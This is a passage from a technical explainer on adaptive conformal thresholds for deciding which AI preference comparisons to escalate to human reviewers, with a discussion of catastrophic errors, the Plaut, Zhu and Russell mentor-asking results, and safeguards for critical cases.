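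| Largest loss B | Possible excess in total loss | Comparisons until the average is within 0.01 of the target | Comparisons sent to people after one loss of size B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 20,100 | none automatically |
| 100 | 300 | 30,000 | about 400 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 120,000 | about 9,400 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,200 | about 100 million | about 10 million |

In the last column, a catastrophic loss of 1,000 raises q from 0.7 to about 5.7. Because q then falls by only 0.0005 per comparison, people make roughly the next 9,400 judgments.

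Bounding the total loss is an improvement on counting misses. Over 10,000 comparisons, the total loss is at most 0.1 × 10,000 + 1,200 = 2,200, so there can be at most two catastrophic losses of 1,000. But the permitted excess is always larger than B, the largest possible single loss, so the bound cannot rule out one loss of that size, however low the target or long the sequence. This is because the update responds only after the loss has happened.

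A smaller step does not help. With η = 0.000005, a loss of 1,000 raises q by only 0.005. But 1/η is 200,000, so the total loss could exceed its target by 201,000, enough for 201 catastrophes. The developer also has to observe each loss and put a number on it. If the developer never finds out that the user took both medicines and fell ill, q does not change.

The method can also control several risks at once by keeping one threshold parameter for each kind of loss and combining them, for example by using the largest. Feldman and colleagues tested this on video from a car, where a model estimated the distance to every point in the image. They aimed to cover 80% of the points in an average frame. When they controlled only this average, coverage at the centre of the image, where an obstacle matters most, fell below 60% in 17% of frames.

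Adding a second target, limiting such failures to 10% of frames, reduced them to 9.9%. It also made the method more conservative everywhere, raising average coverage to 85.6%. A developer could likewise control critical misses alongside ordinary ones, but the second target is also a long-run average, and about one frame in ten still failed at the centre.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

Whether a long-run average is good enough depends on how much harm a few errors can do. In a 2021 essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a setting low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. In such a setting, only the system's average behaviour over long periods matters, and developers can collect new data and retrain before errors add up to serious harm. In a high-stakes setting, a single decision can do irreversible damage.

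The adaptive update suits low-stakes settings. If each miss does little harm and people can repair it, 201 extra misses in 10,000 comparisons may be acceptable.

The guarantee is much less useful when a single error is irreversible. It applies to the long-run share of errors, so it assumes that more comparisons will follow and that a bad start can average out. A catastrophic error may end the sequence or cause harm that 9,999 correct judgments don't offset.

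The stakes of a comparison depend on how its result is used. If the system chooses A as a training label, it adds one wrong label to a set of thousands, and a later round can correct the reward model. If it sends A to a user who then takes both medicines, a later round comes too late to prevent any harm. The guarantee is therefore better suited to deciding which training labels to buy than which answers to act on. Even training labels are low-stakes only if the errors are not all of one kind and developers find them before releasing the policy.

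### Asking for help to avoid a catastrophe

Some theory covers settings with irreversible errors. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can either act or ask a mentor, who shows it the right action or at least the one the mentor would take. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole sequence.

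The product behaves very differently from an average. Suppose the chance of catastrophe at step t is 1/t, starting from the second step. After 10,000 steps, the average chance is below 0.1% and still falling. But the probability of having avoided catastrophe is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 9,999/10,000 = 1/10,000.

A method's average risk can therefore tend to zero even when the method is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues require that, as the number of steps grows, the agent's *total* risk approach the mentor's and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help fall to zero.

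In general this is impossible. They prove that in the worst case an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would have avoided it every time. With further assumptions, they give an algorithm that achieves both aims:

- **The mentor follows a fixed policy.** The same input always gets the same answer.
- **Knowledge carries over between similar inputs.** If the agent copies what the mentor did in a similar case, the extra risk is at most L times the distance between the two cases, for some constant L. The agent doesn't need to know L.
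- **The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable** even without any risk of catastrophe.

Learnability is easiest to see with a finite class. Suppose the mentor follows one of 1,000 known rules, and a learner always predicts what most of the remaining rules recommend. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes. More generally, the Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner, and the theorem applies if this dimension is finite.

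It is infinite even for a rule as simple as "refer the user to a pharmacist if the dose is above some cutoff", because an adversary can keep choosing doses closer to the cutoff. The theorem also covers such rules if the adversary has to draw inputs from a sufficiently spread-out distribution instead of picking them exactly.

Any one of the nine mistakes could be catastrophic here, even though nine mistakes in a long sequence would hardly matter in ordinary online learning. The agent therefore also needs to use similarity between cases to decide when to ask.

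The model resembles escalation in that the agent gets feedback only when it asks. Inputs can depend on everything that happened before, so new kinds of answers from the policy need not violate the model's assumptions. Changes in labellers, instructions or preferences violate them because the mentor's policy is no longer fixed. The assumptions also fail if two labellers would answer the same question differently.

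The similarity condition is hard to meet for text, because "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character but may call for opposite responses. The theorem requires only that some numerical representation of the inputs separates such cases well enough, but the risk has to be tiny at every step. If copying the mentor's action from a similar case adds one percentage point of catastrophic risk each time, the chance of catastrophe over 100 such decisions is 63%.

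Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so they don't count harm the agent causes by making later inputs more dangerous. In iterated RLHF, where the policy produces the next comparisons, that could be a large part of the harm.

### Protecting the critical cases

A developer who still wants to use the adaptive update could add safeguards, the simplest of which is a lower target. This reduces the number of misses in the long run, but the margin of 201 stays the same. Even with a target of zero, only misses move the threshold q. If q starts at 0.6, it takes 80 misses to reach 1, and all ten critical cases could be among them.

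Even if some other method achieved a very low miss rate, a single permitted miss could still be a catastrophe. Ten critical cases in 10,000 are a 0.1% share, so by the argument of Barber and colleagues, limiting misses among them to 10% requires an overall miss rate of 0.01%, or one miss in 10,000. To stay within that limit, a system that is wrong 28.6% of the time when it acts alone could judge only three or four of the 10,000 comparisons by itself. If it were wrong just 1% of the time, it could judge 100.

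Assuming a limit on the size of drift can provide a guarantee for the current step. Suppose the share of scores below any given value changes by at most 0.002 percentage points from one comparison to the next. If a threshold had exactly a 10% chance of a miss 1,000 comparisons ago, that chance is now at most 12%. The assumption fails whenever a new policy or new instructions cause a jump, and it is hard to check before the labels arrive.

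The guarantee for DriftOCP by Liang and colleagues allows for jumps, but it limits the sum of coverage errors over time. An average error of one percentage point over 10,000 comparisons is consistent with 111 comparisons at which a miss was certain. In either case, the chance of a miss at a given step is an average over all the comparisons that might come up. To say anything specifically about the medicines, the developer must also assume that people's preferences vary smoothly between similar comparisons. Barber and colleagues note that methods built on such assumptions achieve coverage for individual cases only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

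A separate threshold for critical cases keeps results on ordinary judgments from masking misses on the critical ones. But with only ten critical cases per round, the bound on their miss rate is uninformative at the usual step size. With a 10% target, a step size of 1 and a starting threshold of 1 would allow at most one miss among the ten, because after a miss, every later set in the round includes both labels. That is about the best a guarantee about averages can offer, but it still allows one catastrophic miss, which is too many.

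The separate threshold also can't rest on much evidence. Suppose a developer lets the system act alone on critical cases only if its error rate is below one in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 critical judgments in a row without an error, or 30,000 rounds at ten critical judgments per round.

The remaining option is to send every critical case to a person, whatever the prediction set. The decision then doesn't depend on the threshold, and the extra reviews add little work. In the earlier example, a round of 10,000 already had 6,500 escalations, so ten more would make little difference. Even if a developer flagged 200 comparisons to be safe, the work would grow by only about 3%.

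But someone or something has to recognise the critical cases. If a filter catches each of the ten with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, there is a 40% chance that it misses at least one, which then gets an ordinary threshold. This is a good reason to flag too many cases, though flagging more doesn't help with dangers that nobody thought of.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer is wrong about 5% of critical cases, the chance of at least one error in ten is again 40%. If two reviewers judge each case independently and discuss any disagreement, both would have to be wrong about the same case, and the chance falls to about 2.5%. The gain is smaller if the reviewers share a bias, such as favouring confident answers. For the question about the medicines, a pharmacist would be a better second reviewer than another labeller from the same pool.

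The developer should also leave these cases out of the adaptive update. If the system treats 200 reviewed comparisons as two-label sets, none can be a miss, and together they lower q by 0.1. The update would then allow about 20 more misses among the unflagged judgments.
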